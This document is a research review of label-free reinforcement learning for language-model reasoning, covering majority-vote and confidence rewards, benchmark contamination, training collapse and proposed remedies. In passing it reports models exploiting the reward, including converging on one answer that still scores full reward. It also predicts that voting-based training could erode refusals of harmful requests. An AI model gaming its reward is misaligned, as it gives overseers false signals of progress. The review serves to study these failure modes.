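Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice, once on majority votes and once on true answers. Both runs used the same problems in the same order, with 256 problems per step and 16 responses per problem. At step 20 of the majority run, the majority-vote update still moved the model 98% as far in the true-answer direction as the true-answer update would have, and the angle between the two updates was only 14 degrees.

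They tested the model on the 134 hardest problems in MATH500, which were almost entirely separate from the training data. Before training, the majority answer among the model's 64 responses was wrong on 66 of these problems. After 20 steps of training on votes, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66 and had become wrong on 3 of the other 68. Resampling without training would have corrected about 7% of the wrong majorities, or roughly five problems. This is stronger evidence of transfer than the two problems He and colleagues tested. Better formatting is also a less likely explanation, because the vote ignores responses without a readable answer.

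A net gain can hide losses on individual problems, so *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the ratio of problems whose pseudo-labels become more accurate during training to those whose pseudo-labels become less accurate.

On these hard problems, the run did not reproduce TTRL's result. Single-response accuracy doubled from 18.5% to 37.4% but stayed below the 50.3% that the starting model's vote had already reached. TTRL trained for longer, and on the test questions themselves, so its larger gains may depend on conditions that Wilson and colleagues did not examine.

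Training on true answers also remained ahead. The next table covers all of MATH500 after 20 steps.

| Measure | Majority vote | True answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in single-response accuracy (points) | 23.7 | 26.2 |
| Accuracy of the vote among 64, from 74.7% before training (%) | 77.2 | 84.5 |

Training on votes produced about 90% of the gain in single-response accuracy but only about a quarter of the gain in majority-vote accuracy. The model mostly learned to give, in a single attempt, answers it could already find by voting. Doubling the batch to 512 problems did not close the gap at step 10, so the gap probably doesn't come from errors that a larger batch would average out.

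One possible cause is that small errors persist from step to step. Between steps 3 and 11, the errors at different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.40 for the true-answer gradients. This shared part is small but doesn't cancel over time, so the accumulated error grew slightly faster than it would have if each step's error had pointed forwards or backwards at random.

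The evidence has other limits. The training runs used one model, with two runs per reward, and lasted at most 26 steps. After step 15, the entropy of the model trained on votes rose sharply, and Wilson and colleagues did not analyse what followed.

### Why the gains can still end in collapse

Mistakes cancel out only while they differ from problem to problem. In the collapse described by Ye and colleagues, the mistakes became identical, with nearly every response ending in 1. Each wrong vote then pushed the model towards the same answer, and a larger batch would have added more mistakes in the same direction. Correct responses also became rare, so they did little to offset the mistakes.

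A model can therefore improve early in training and still collapse later. At first, its mistakes vary, so the updates they produce mostly cancel, while the updates from correct votes share a direction. If one answer then starts to win on many unrelated problems, the updates from errors begin to align with one another too. The runs by Wilson and colleagues were too short to show this change, so the predicted rise in coherence before collapse still needs testing.

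Wilson and colleagues also expect errors to accumulate when a model sees the same problems repeatedly. The 32-problem run by He and colleagues seems to contradict this, since the model revisited its wrong majority answers hundreds of times without collapsing. But GRPO makes no further update for a problem once all eight responses agree, so training may have stopped reinforcing each wrong answer before the error could spread to other problems.

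To keep errors from lining up, Wilson and colleagues recommend taking votes from the current model and using fresh, varied problems. At step 20, labels from the starting model were almost as accurate as new votes, but they delivered only 63% of the true-answer update, compared with 98% for new votes. Their misdirection was also slightly higher (0.29 versus 0.24). Shafayat and colleagues, however, got similar final accuracy from fixed labels, with much more stable training. The two findings are consistent if fixed labels mainly slow the model's learning. Fixed labels also keep a popular wrong answer from winning votes on new problems, which blocks the feedback that makes errors line up.

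## For which models, tasks and datasets do the gains hold?

Much of the evidence for label-free training comes from Qwen2.5 models and a few mathematics benchmarks. These models also improve on these benchmarks when the reward is unrelated to the right answer, so a higher score alone doesn't show that a model learned anything from being rewarded for confidence or agreement.

### Random and wrong rewards

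In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps under several rewards. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH500.

| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | Matching the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Matching the starting model's most common answer among 64 | 27.1 |
| Wrong majority | The same, but only on problems where that answer was wrong | 24.1 |
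| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Putting anything in the answer box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin flip produced about four fifths of the gain from majority-vote rewards, so the majority-vote result is weaker evidence for rewarding agreement than it would seem on its own.

With random rewards, GRPO pushes each token's probability up as often as down, so the pushes should cancel. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to GRPO's clipping rule, which upsets this balance. In an example from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the rule takes effect once a token's probability has changed by 20%. It then blocks pushes further from the starting probability but allows pushes back towards it. A token that starts at 0.85 can't reach its upper limit of 1.02, so only the lower limit can affect it and the net push is upward. A token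 that starts at 0.5 can reach both limits, 0.4 and 0.6, and gets no consistent push. Random rewards can therefore strengthen whatever the model already does with high probability, as confidence rewards do by design. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly finds that clipped training on random rewards mostly changes the model's entropy.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code in its solutions without running it. Shao and colleagues found that 60.9% of its responses with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without. Every spurious reward raised the share of responses with code from 65% to around 90% or more. Prompts and rewards that only encouraged code also raised accuracy. But the increase in code can't explain the whole gain. If each kind of response had stayed as accurate as before, a rise from 65% to 90% would have added about 8 percentage points to accuracy, and a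 rise to 100% would have added less than 12.

The results differed in other model families. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved under every reward except the random one. Two versions of OLMo 2 improved substantially only when the reward used true answers, and the Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse under spurious rewards. Shao and colleagues also ran TTRL itself on ten models, and it helped the Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not the others.

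### Test questions in the training data

Qwen2.5 may also have seen the test questions during training. Wu and colleagues gave models the beginning of a benchmark question and checked whether they could supply the rest. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question, which is about whether 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, word for word and then answered it correctly. The table shows how often models exactly reproduced the rest of a question from its first 60%.

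| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. The Qwen model completed no questions from the two benchmarks that appeared after Qwen2.5's release. This is strong evidence that the older questions were in its training data, often with their solutions. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Qwen's technical report on the mathematics models acknowledges possible contamination from MATH.

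It is less certain that memorization caused the gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on spurious rewards switches the model from general reasoning to retrieving memorized answers. If so, contamination would also inflate the gains from majority voting, since a memorized answer is likely to win the vote.

Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions to test rewards on problems that no model could have seen. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions and tested it on 300 others, once with five calculation steps per expression and once with ten. The answers were long decimals, so the reward based on the true answer gave partial credit for close answers. With this reward, the model improved steadily and ended with a higher score than the starting model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards and wrong majority labels brought at most small, unstable gains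 with five steps, and these gains largely disappeared with ten.

The experiment supports the contamination explanation but doesn't rule out the others. Long decimal arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in other ways besides being new to the model. Wu and colleagues report that on the ten-step problems the model's token probabilities were often near 0.5, where clipping doesn't consistently push them in either direction. They didn't test an ordinary majority vote or a confidence reward, so the result doesn't show that those would fail on new problems.

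The 2025 AIME allows a more direct comparison because it has the same form as the 2024 one. On the 2024 problems, Shao and colleagues found that random rewards, rewards for wrong answers and format rewards each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by about 10 points, compared with 15 for rewarding correct answers. On the 2025 problems, rewarding correct answers was clearly better, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, where 4.5 points is little more than one of the competition's 30 problems.

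### Evidence that more than memory is involved

TTRL helps some models that show little sign of having memorized the questions, so memorization can't easily explain those gains. Besides the Llama-3.1 result given earlier, Zuo and colleagues raised MATH500 accuracy from 43.9% to 61.6% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, from 42.3% to 52.4% for DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct and from 52.4% to 57.8% for Ministral-8B-Instruct. Shao and colleagues saw little benefit from the same method outside the Qwen family, and it isn't clear why. Zuo and colleagues found that TTRL is sensitive to the sampling temperature and the number of passes over the data, so differences in these settings may explain part of the gap.

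TTRL has also done well on tests that include newer problems. In the comparison by Wang, Wang and colleagues described earlier, it raised Qwen3-8B's average score on four benchmarks, including the 2025 AIME, by more than ten points. The average doesn't show how much of the gain came from the 2025 AIME.

Random rewards affect other model families under some conditions. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens. The outcome depended sharply on whether the prompt also contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. A prompt can therefore elicit useful behaviour, and random updates can reinforce it, even when the training data contain no real problem.

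*Checking the Checkers* (2026) compares clipping, contamination and model strength as explanations for the gains from random rewards. According to the model-strength explanation, the clipping bias is too small to matter, and strong models outside the Qwen family can gain too. The paper leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

### Low starting scores

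A reported gain also depends on how well the researchers measured the starting model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, three of them about confidence rewards, and compared the starting scores in each with official or standardized ones. Most of the papers reported starting scores that were much too low, and in quite a few cases the trained model scored below the properly measured starting model. Chandak and colleagues suggest causes such as the wrong prompt format, an unsuitable sampling temperature, a shorter output limit and poor extraction of answers, all of which a user could fix without training.

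Graphcore's summary of *Spurious Rewards* gives the disputed scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 as 49.4% and 64.3%. Wu and colleagues measured a larger effect from the chat template, the fixed layout that marks the user's message and the model's reply. The model scored 72.2% without the template and about 51% with it. It is a base model, and its training had not prepared it for this layout.

The size of the gains in Shao and colleagues' results depends on the baseline. These would be the gains of their final scores over each one.

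| Reward | Final accuracy (%) | From 49.4% | From 64.3% | From 72.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 78.5 | 29.1 | 14.2 | 6.3 |
| Majority vote | 76.5 | 27.1 | 12.2 | 4.3 |
| Wrong majority | 73.5 | 24.1 | 9.2 | 1.3 |
| Random | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 | −1.4 |
| Format | 63.2 | 13.8 | −1.1 | −9.0 |

These comparisons are rough because the evaluations differed in other ways, but they suggest that a low baseline makes label-free training look closer to labelled training than it is. Majority voting achieves 93% of the gain from true answers when measured from a baseline of 49.4%, but only about two thirds when measured from 72.2%. TTRL does better against the higher baseline, since it brought the same model to 83.4%, but it trained on the test questions themselves.

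Starting accuracies also differ between papers for models other than Qwen. Shao and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct starts at 36.8% on MATH500, while Zuo and colleagues report 48.6%. That difference of almost 12 points is larger than many of the gains in this field, so gains are hard to compare across papers.

### Small and large training sets

The size of the training set affects how long a gain lasts. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the majority reward on random subsets of DAPO, ranging from 32 to 16,384 problems. Each run lasted 600 steps, with 32 problems per step. Training stayed stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. Across three random seeds, it never collapsed on the 32-problem set and always did on the 512-problem set.

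The model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and about once in the largest, so repetition alone doesn't cause the collapse. As described earlier, He and colleagues argue that training stays stable on small sets because a few problems change the model only locally. This stability limits what the model can learn, because its responses to the 32 problems soon agreed almost completely.

The boundary between 128 and 512 problems is specific to this model and these settings, since Shafayat and colleagues got good results with 919 AIME problems.

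He and colleagues also trained for one pass over each of four full datasets. On the two largest, with about 40,000 and 56,000 problems, the model showed clear signs of exploiting the reward, while training on MATH and DAPO was still steady or improving. This comparison is weaker because a pass over a larger dataset also takes more steps.

Small sets are typical of test-time training, in which the model trains on the questions it has to answer. He and colleagues trained the same model on 40 AMC problems without their answers. Accuracy on those problems rose and then held steady, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME also improved. Training on all of DAPO, with the same number of problems per step, produced the usual rise and fall in accuracy. The majority reward may therefore be most reliable for adapting a model to a fixed set of unanswered questions, rather than for training it indefinitely.

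### Model family and earlier training

He and colleagues trained 11 Qwen and Llama models on DAPO with the majority reward. The results depended heavily on each model's earlier training. Reward accuracy fell to near zero by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model, but stayed above 80% throughout for a model of the same size that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, while a version fine-tuned on example responses improved at first and collapsed later.

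Instruction tuning had different effects in the Qwen2.5 and Llama families. Among the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, the instruction-tuned version reached almost complete agreement by step 180, as the base version did, while the mathematics version remained stable. Among the 8-billion-parameter Llama models, the base version collapsed first and the mathematics version second, while the instruction-tuned version lasted the longest. Newer Qwen3 models were more stable than their Qwen2.5 counterparts.

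These results suggest that labels such as "base" and "instruct" don't reliably predict stability. The results fit better with the idea that training stays stable longer when the model's common answers are more often right, though He and colleagues did not isolate this from other differences between the models.

### Do larger models do better?

Zuo and colleagues write that TTRL "naturally scales", because larger models vote more accurately, which improves the rewards. After training, average accuracy over four benchmarks was 41.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 54.9% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. For the general-purpose models, it was 48.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and 51.1% for Qwen2.5-32B.

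The second comparison modestly supports the claim. Before training, the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 32.4%, below the smaller model's 33.8%. A model more than four times as large was presumably better at mathematics, so its low score suggests a problem with the prompt, the format or the length limit. Part of its gain probably came from fixing that problem.

By contrast, He and colleagues found that smaller models stayed stable for longer during training. Qwen3-1.7B-Base lasted much longer than Qwen3-4B-Base, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra mathematics training lasted about 40 steps longer than its 8-billion-parameter counterpart. They suggest that larger models are more sensitive to noisy rewards. The training settings may also have suited the larger models less well, because they had been tuned on the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

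The two findings can both be true. Zuo and colleagues measured accuracy after training on small test sets, while He and colleagues measured the time to collapse on a large training set. A larger model's votes may be more accurate at first, and the model may still converge faster on a wrong answer later. Each finding rests on only two pairs of models, and the largest model in these studies is the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, so neither trend can safely be extended to much larger models.

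### Collapse as a test of the starting model

He and colleagues measure how long a model lasts by its Model Collapse Step, the step at which reward accuracy drops below 1% during training with the majority reward. A model that collapses later should also gain more from ordinary training with true answers, so a developer could use a short label-free run to choose which model to train.

He and colleagues tested whether the collapse step predicts how much a model gains from labelled training, using seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. They measured the gain as each model's improvement on the 2024 AIME after one pass over DAPO with true answers. They report a strong correlation between this gain and the collapse step, but give no coefficient. The collapse step predicted the gain better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 before training did.

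To reduce the compute the test needs, He and colleagues used settings that bring on collapse sooner, with one problem per update and eight rollouts per problem. The seven models collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps, 662 in total. At up to 7,000 tokens per response and 32 problems per step, this comes to 1.19 billion tokens. Labelled training of all seven models would take 6.66 billion, 5.6 times as many. Changing the number of rollouts or the size of the updates left the ranking of the models roughly the same.

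The correlation may be less useful than it seems, because much of it could come from the gap between the three models that collapsed within 22 steps and the other four, which lasted at least 112. The test for gains also relied on the 2024 AIME, which Qwen2.5 seems to have partly memorized.

He and colleagues say that the measure needs no true answers, but calculating reward accuracy requires them. A developer could train without answers but would need another sign of collapse. Near-unanimous agreement would not be enough, because the stable 32-problem run also reached it.

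### Science and graph problems

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* compares majority voting with self-certainty on mathematics, science and graph problems. The graph problems require the model to carry out a discrete algorithm. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 and Llama models on 1,024 problems at a time. They used the true answers to exclude problems that a model solved in all or none of 16 attempts, which would not be possible without labels.

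Even with this help, training on self-certainty collapsed in every setting. Majority voting produced lasting gains only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, in mathematics and science. Qwen2.5-3B improved in science for a while but collapsed after 500 steps, by which time it had converged on a single output. At 64 problems per step, 500 steps is about 31 passes over the data. The successful Intuitor runs by Zhao and colleagues made only one pass over a larger set, so the results don't contradict each other.

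The Llama models failed in this study, although Zuo and colleagues had improved them with the same kind of reward. This may be because Zuo and colleagues trained on the test questions, while this study used separate problems for training. Ye and colleagues also trained on separate problems and gained about three points from majority voting on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but they used the best checkpoint if a run collapsed.

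To look for the cause, the researchers used another language model to judge whether each response's reasoning supported its final answer. In mathematics, the reasoning supported Llama's correct answers much less often than Qwen's, although Llama's responses were more varied. Variety alone therefore doesn't prevent a model from learning poorly.

The researchers then tried to fix this in Llama-3.2-3B before reinforcement learning. They gave some versions extra pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They also fine-tuned models on 43,500 problems, using either full reasoning traces or only the final written solutions. Under the majority reward, the versions trained on traces improved, and the one that also had the extra pretraining improved most. The versions trained only on solutions did not improve, even with the extra pretraining, and neither did the standard instruction-tuned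 model.

This is good evidence that preparation can decide whether majority voting works, at least for one small model in mathematics. But the preparation used labels, because the researchers kept only traces that ended in correct answers. The later stage needed no further labels, though it relied on that preparation.

### Programming

Jin and colleagues tested only confidence rewards on code, because two correct programs seldom have the same text. The table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter model's LiveCodeBench accuracy in their runs described earlier.

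| Reward | Peak accuracy | Later accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.2% at step 50 | 9.3% at step 200 |
| Negative token entropy | 16.6% at step 30 | 13.9% at step 160 |
| Average log-probability | 15.1% at step 50 | 13.9% at step 170 |
| Gap between the two likeliest tokens | 15.0% at step 40 | 13.3% at step 150 |

Training on test results reached 15.4% at step 100, so the confidence rewards were competitive at their peaks. But someone without test cases would not know when to stop training. The comparison also depended on the length limit. When the models could write up to 16,000 tokens, training on test results led 17.9% to 14.7% at step 80.

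Jin and colleagues tested whether confidence could replace test cases early in training. They took models trained on self-certainty and trained them for 40 more steps on test results. The model from step 50 reached 15.1% accuracy, about the same as training on test results from the beginning, while those from steps 80 and 105 reached only 12.5% and 12.0%. A short warm-up may save some test cases, but it did not improve the final result. In mathematics, however, Zhao and colleagues found a gain of almost three points from rewarding confidence first.

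Test-time training was less reliable on LiveCodeBench than in the AMC experiment. Jin and colleagues trained on 279 LiveCodeBench problems without using the problems' tests. Responses began to shorten sharply at around step 70, later than with the larger training set, and accuracy with self-certainty as the reward fell from 16% to 10%. A small dataset evidently slows the damage from confidence rewards but doesn't always prevent it. Responses also became shorter in two larger models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and, less uniformly, Qwen3-4B.

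All of these tasks ask for a self-contained function. Jin and colleagues did not test tasks that span a whole code repository, where test cases are harder to get and a label-free reward would be more useful.

### Shared misconceptions and harmful requests

A model's wrong answers often differ from one another in competition mathematics, but they are more likely to agree on questions where many people share a false belief. If a model has learned the false idea that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun, most of its responses may repeat it, and rewarding either confidence or agreement would reinforce it. The closest test in these studies is a run by He and colleagues on 32 problems with popular wrong answers, after which the model gave those answers almost unanimously. These were all mathematics problems, so the result doesn't show how common such false majorities are in fields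 like medicine or history.

Test-time training may use whatever prompts users send, including harmful requests. The benchmarks in these studies measure problem-solving, so they don't show whether a model still refuses such requests after training. Judging by the reward formulas, that could depend on how the program treats a refusal. If it counts refusals as answers and most responses refuse, the majority reward makes refusal more common. But the program may ignore responses without a readable answer, as it often does in mathematics. Then if seven of eight responses refuse and one complies, the compliant response wins the vote. GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65 and penalizes all seven refusals. This is a prediction from the formulas, and measuring the size of the effect would take an experiment with harmful prompts.

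## Can a better reward prevent collapse without outside information?

Rewards built only from a model's own outputs can delay or prevent collapse, but they can't reliably turn a wrong majority into a right one. OM-GRPO and PC-Dr.DPO, described earlier, mainly change how an update uses the vote, while the methods below change the reward itself. Co-rewarding takes its labels from somewhere other than the current vote. RESTRAIN and selective-complementary learning rely less on weak votes, and EVOL-RL and DARE are meant to keep the model's answers varied.

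### Labels from a reworded question or a slower copy

TTRL takes its label from the same responses it rewards. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) offers three ways to separate the label's source from the responses being rewarded.

Co-rewarding-I pairs each question with a reworded version that has the same answer. The model answers both, and the majority answer to each wording becomes the label for the responses to the other. Suppose the original wording produces the eight rollouts used earlier, with four votes for 15, three for 12 (the correct answer) and one for 20, while the reworded question gets five votes for 12 and three for 15. The three responses to the original that end in 12 now have an advantage of +1.29 instead of −1. But 15 becomes the label for the reworded question, so the three responses there that end in 15 also get +1.29. Both wordings train the same parameters,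 so when their majority answers differ, the two updates oppose each other and mostly weaken the push towards either answer.

A model that answered 1 to every question would still earn the maximum reward, because it would give the same answer to both wordings. Zhang and colleagues argue only that such shortcuts become harder to reach.

Co-rewarding-II takes the vote from a teacher, a slowly updated copy of the model. GRPO with a KL penalty already keeps a reference model, which can serve as the teacher, although it now has to generate responses. After each step, the teacher's parameters become α times their old values plus (1 − α) times the model's. If α stayed at 0.99 and the model stopped changing, the teacher would close about 63% of the gap between them in 100 steps. Co-rewarding-II raises α during training, so the teacher follows the model quickly at first and hardly changes by the end.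 This is a compromise between TTRL's fresh votes and the fixed labels that Shafayat and colleagues tested. Co-rewarding-III combines the two ideas by using the teacher's vote on one wording of a question to label the model's responses to the other.

The table gives percentage accuracy for Qwen3-8B-Base after training on MATH.

| Training | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
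| None | 72.4 | 27.8 | 20.9 | 3.8 |
| True answers | 82.6 | 87.3 | 54.2 | 17.2 |
| Majority vote | 79.8 | 89.8 | 49.1 | 15.8 |
| Co-rewarding-I | 81.2 | 93.7 | 51.2 | 15.1 |
| Co-rewarding-II | 80.8 | 92.4 | 53.5 | 14.5 |
| Co-rewarding-III | 81.4 | 91.0 | 54.1 | 13.3 |

Averaged over the four benchmarks, the first two versions match training with true answers, at 60.3%, and the majority vote reaches 58.6%. The match depends on GSM8K, because on the other three benchmarks training with true answers averages 51.3%, the three versions between 49.2% and 49.6%, and the majority vote 48.2%. On the AIME, all three versions did slightly worse than the majority vote. The untrained model solved only 27.8% of the school problems in GSM8K but 72.4% of the harder ones in MATH500, so much of the gain on GSM8K probably came from finishing and formatting responses.

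### Trusting weak votes less

Yu, Su and colleagues (2025) base *RESTRAIN* on the observation that a majority answer is much less likely to be right when few responses support it. Their method makes three changes to GRPO.

- It treats every answer in the group as a possible label, computes the loss for each, and adds the losses with weights that increase with the answers' vote shares.
- If no answer has enough votes, it sets all the rewards to zero and subtracts a constant from every advantage, so that every response in the group becomes less likely.
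- It multiplies each question's update by a weight based on how consistently the starting model answered that question. The weight stays fixed, so the model cannot increase it by becoming more confident.

If the label weights equal the vote shares in the eight-rollout example, each correct response (ending in 12) has a combined advantage of −0.06, compared with −1 under the majority vote. Each response ending in 15 gets +0.16, and the one ending in 20 gets −0.46. The update still favours the wrong answer but barely penalizes the right one.

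The group penalty is meant to make the model explore other lines of reasoning, but its average effect may be small. Subtracting the same constant in every group would have no effect on average, because the average gradient of ln p(y) is zero. RESTRAIN subtracts it only in groups where the leading answer happens to have few votes, so in an idealized update the penalty would fall slightly more on rare answers than on the leading one. Clipping and repeated updates on the same rollouts could change this.

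Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 14,000 DAPO problems and averaged its accuracy over six benchmarks. RESTRAIN raised the average from 38.0% to 51.0%, compared with 42.2% for TTRL, 43.1% for fixed majority labels and 51.4% for true answers. RESTRAIN came close to true answers because of its results on science questions. On a set of science and mathematics questions from MMLU, it scored 80.9%, while training with true answers scored 73.7%. On the four mathematics benchmarks, RESTRAIN averaged 46.1%, true answers 49.0% and TTRL 40.0%. With OctoThinker-8B, a model derived from Llama, the six-benchmark averages were 35.8% for RESTRAIN, 39.6% for true answers and 30.6% for TTRL.

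Selective-complementary reinforcement learning (SCRL), described in *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), uses the leading answer as a positive label only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. In the eight rollouts, the answer 15 has half the votes, but it leads the answer 12 by exactly 12.5 points, so SCRL gives no positive label.

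SCRL also uses negative labels. It marks an answer as wrong if fewer than 12.5% of the responses give it and those responses have at least the group's average token entropy. The entropy condition is meant to spare answers that are rare but confident. Accepted answers get a reward equal to their vote share, and rejected ones get a small penalty. Every answer's reward is also raised slightly if its entropy is below the group's average and lowered slightly if it is above.

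On AMC questions, the negative labels were almost always correct. This accuracy is easy to achieve, because if ten different rare answers appear, at least nine must be wrong. Removing the negative labels still hurt performance the most in tests on Qwen2.5-3B.

| Version | AIME 2025 (%) | AMC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.9 | 23.2 |
| Full SCRL | 8.4 | 41.5 |
| Leading answer always accepted | 3.9 | 41.8 |
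| No negative labels | 1.2 | 37.7 |
| Negative labels without the entropy condition | 3.6 | 39.3 |

The AIME has 30 questions, so the largest difference in that column is about two problems. On the AMC, abstaining made no measurable difference.

With 32 responses per vote, SCRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average over five benchmarks to 49.3%, compared with 41.6% for TTRL. Most of the difference comes from Minerva, where TTRL's accuracy peaked at 14.5% and then fell, while SCRL's reached 41.6%. Without Minerva, SCRL's average lead is 2.8 points, nearly all from the 2025 AIME. This is good evidence that SCRL can prevent a collapse, but weaker evidence that it improves a run that would have been stable anyway.

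Abstaining can also lower accuracy. On Minerva, Qwen2.5-3B scored 29.5% with SCRL and 31.6% with TTRL. Yan and colleagues suggest that the smaller model lacked the physics knowledge for these questions, and that different ways of writing the same correct answer split its votes. SCRL then abstained so often that the model had few positive examples to learn from.

### Keeping the answers varied

EVOL-RL, introduced in *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025), keeps the majority vote but also rewards unusual reasoning. Every majority response earns between 0.5 and 1, and every minority response earns between −1 and −0.5. Within each range, responses with more novel reasoning earn more. A separate model turns each response's reasoning into a vector, and novelty is high when that vector is unlike the others. EVOL-RL also adds a small bonus for high token entropy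 and raises the upper clipping limit so that a rare, highly rewarded response can gain more probability in one update.

If novelty is evenly spaced within each band, the four responses ending in 15 get advantages between +0.65 and +1.29, and the other four get between −0.65 and −1.29. A correct minority response with distinctive reasoning therefore still gets a negative advantage, though one closer to zero than under a plain vote. The most novel minority response could get a positive advantage only if the leading answer had less than about a sixth of the votes.

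Zhou and colleagues compared several label-free methods for training Qwen3-4B-Base on the MATH500 questions. The first three columns of figures show pass@1 and the last three show pass@16, both in percent.

| Method | MATH500, pass@1 | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@16 | AIME 2024, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4 | 10.0 | 5.5 | 89.6 | 32.4 | 30.0 |
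| TTRL | 79.3 | 10.0 | 7.2 | 83.2 | 28.0 | 29.9 |
| EMPO | 79.9 | 11.8 | 9.5 | 88.9 | 31.6 | 26.3 |
| Co-rewarding-I | 77.6 | 13.6 | 10.5 | 89.2 | 25.9 | 30.3 |
| EVOL-RL | 79.8 | 19.0 | 16.1 | 93.8 | 43.2 | 41.9 |

EVOL-RL was the only method that raised pass@16 on all three benchmarks. It scored an average of 5.3 points higher than TTRL on pass@1 and 11.8 points higher on pass@16 across two model sizes, three training sets and five benchmarks.

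The novelty reward is only part of the reason EVOL-RL works. Removing it cut pass@1 on the 2024 AIME from 19.0% to 12.1%, and removing only the higher clipping limit cut it almost as much, to 12.2%. The same three components also helped when the reward came from true answers, raising pass@16 on the 2024 AIME by 12.7 points over plain GRPO. Much of the benefit therefore comes from better exploration in general, not from repairing the vote. Longer reasoning may also contribute. Between steps 40 and 105, the average response grew from 593 to 1,983 tokens under EVOL-RL and shrank from 524 to 488 under TTRL.

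Zhou and colleagues also measured, among problems where the majority answer was wrong, the share with at least one correct response. Between steps 40 and 105, this share rose from 45.3% to 55.5% under EVOL-RL and fell from 45.1% to 38.3% under TTRL. Over the full 180 steps, it stayed near 50% under EVOL-RL and fell from 46.6% to 34.4% under TTRL. It is unclear whether the variety would last in a longer run, because at eight problems per step, this one covered the data fewer than three times.

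DARE rewards the whole distribution of answers. Du, Huang and Li (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, assume that more probable answers are more likely to be correct, but they also use the model's confidence. For an answer a with n(a) of the M votes and an average token entropy of u(a), the reward has two parts:

- a share proportional to n(a)/u(a), rescaled so that the shares of all the answers sum to one;
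- a bonus of α(1 − n(a)/M)(1 − u(a)), which is largest for answers that are rare and confident.

DARE also drops answers whose share falls below a threshold.

On five benchmarks, DARE averaged 42.2% with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 48.6% with Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 39.6% and 46.6% for TTRL. (The averages printed in the paper are about two points higher than the means of its columns, but the gaps are the same.) The largest gain, from 15.8% to 19.8% with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the 2024 AIME, is about one problem. The bonus did little without the threshold. On the AIME, the shares alone brought Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to 16.6%, and adding the bonus brought it to 17.2%. For Qwen3-1.7B, adding the bonus lowered accuracy from 24.7% to 24.3%.

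### How much exploration is enough?

Researchers usually use trial and error to set the strength of exploration terms, meaning any terms that keep the model's answers spread out. Hwang and Hwang calculated how strong these terms must be in a simplified setting that follows the average update on one problem and ignores sampling noise.

In their simplest case, the reward for an answer is the chance that another response agrees with it, and a smoothing term with coefficient c pulls the n possible answers towards equal probability. If the leading answer has a share M and the others split the rest equally, the two forces balance when

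c = n/(n − 1) · M(1 − M)

A balance is stable if M is above one half, so the model returns to it after a small disturbance. If M is below one half, a small disturbance pushes the leading answer's probability away from the balance, up or down. The right-hand side is largest at M = 1/2, where it equals n/(4(n − 1)), or 0.28 for ten answers. If the left-hand side is above this value, the answers always spread out evenly. If it is below 1/n, or 0.10, the even spread is unstable and one answer always takes over. Between these two values, the outcome depends on the starting point.

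| Coefficient | Stable outcomes with ten answers |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | One answer at 95% |
| 0.20 | One answer at 76%, or all ten at 10% |
| 0.30 | All ten at 10% |

With a smoothing coefficient of 0.20, a leading answer that starts above 24% rises to 76%, and one that starts below 24% falls back to 10%. A takeover is therefore easiest to prevent early in training. But smoothing strong enough to prevent a takeover from any starting point also removes every preference the model had, including correct ones.

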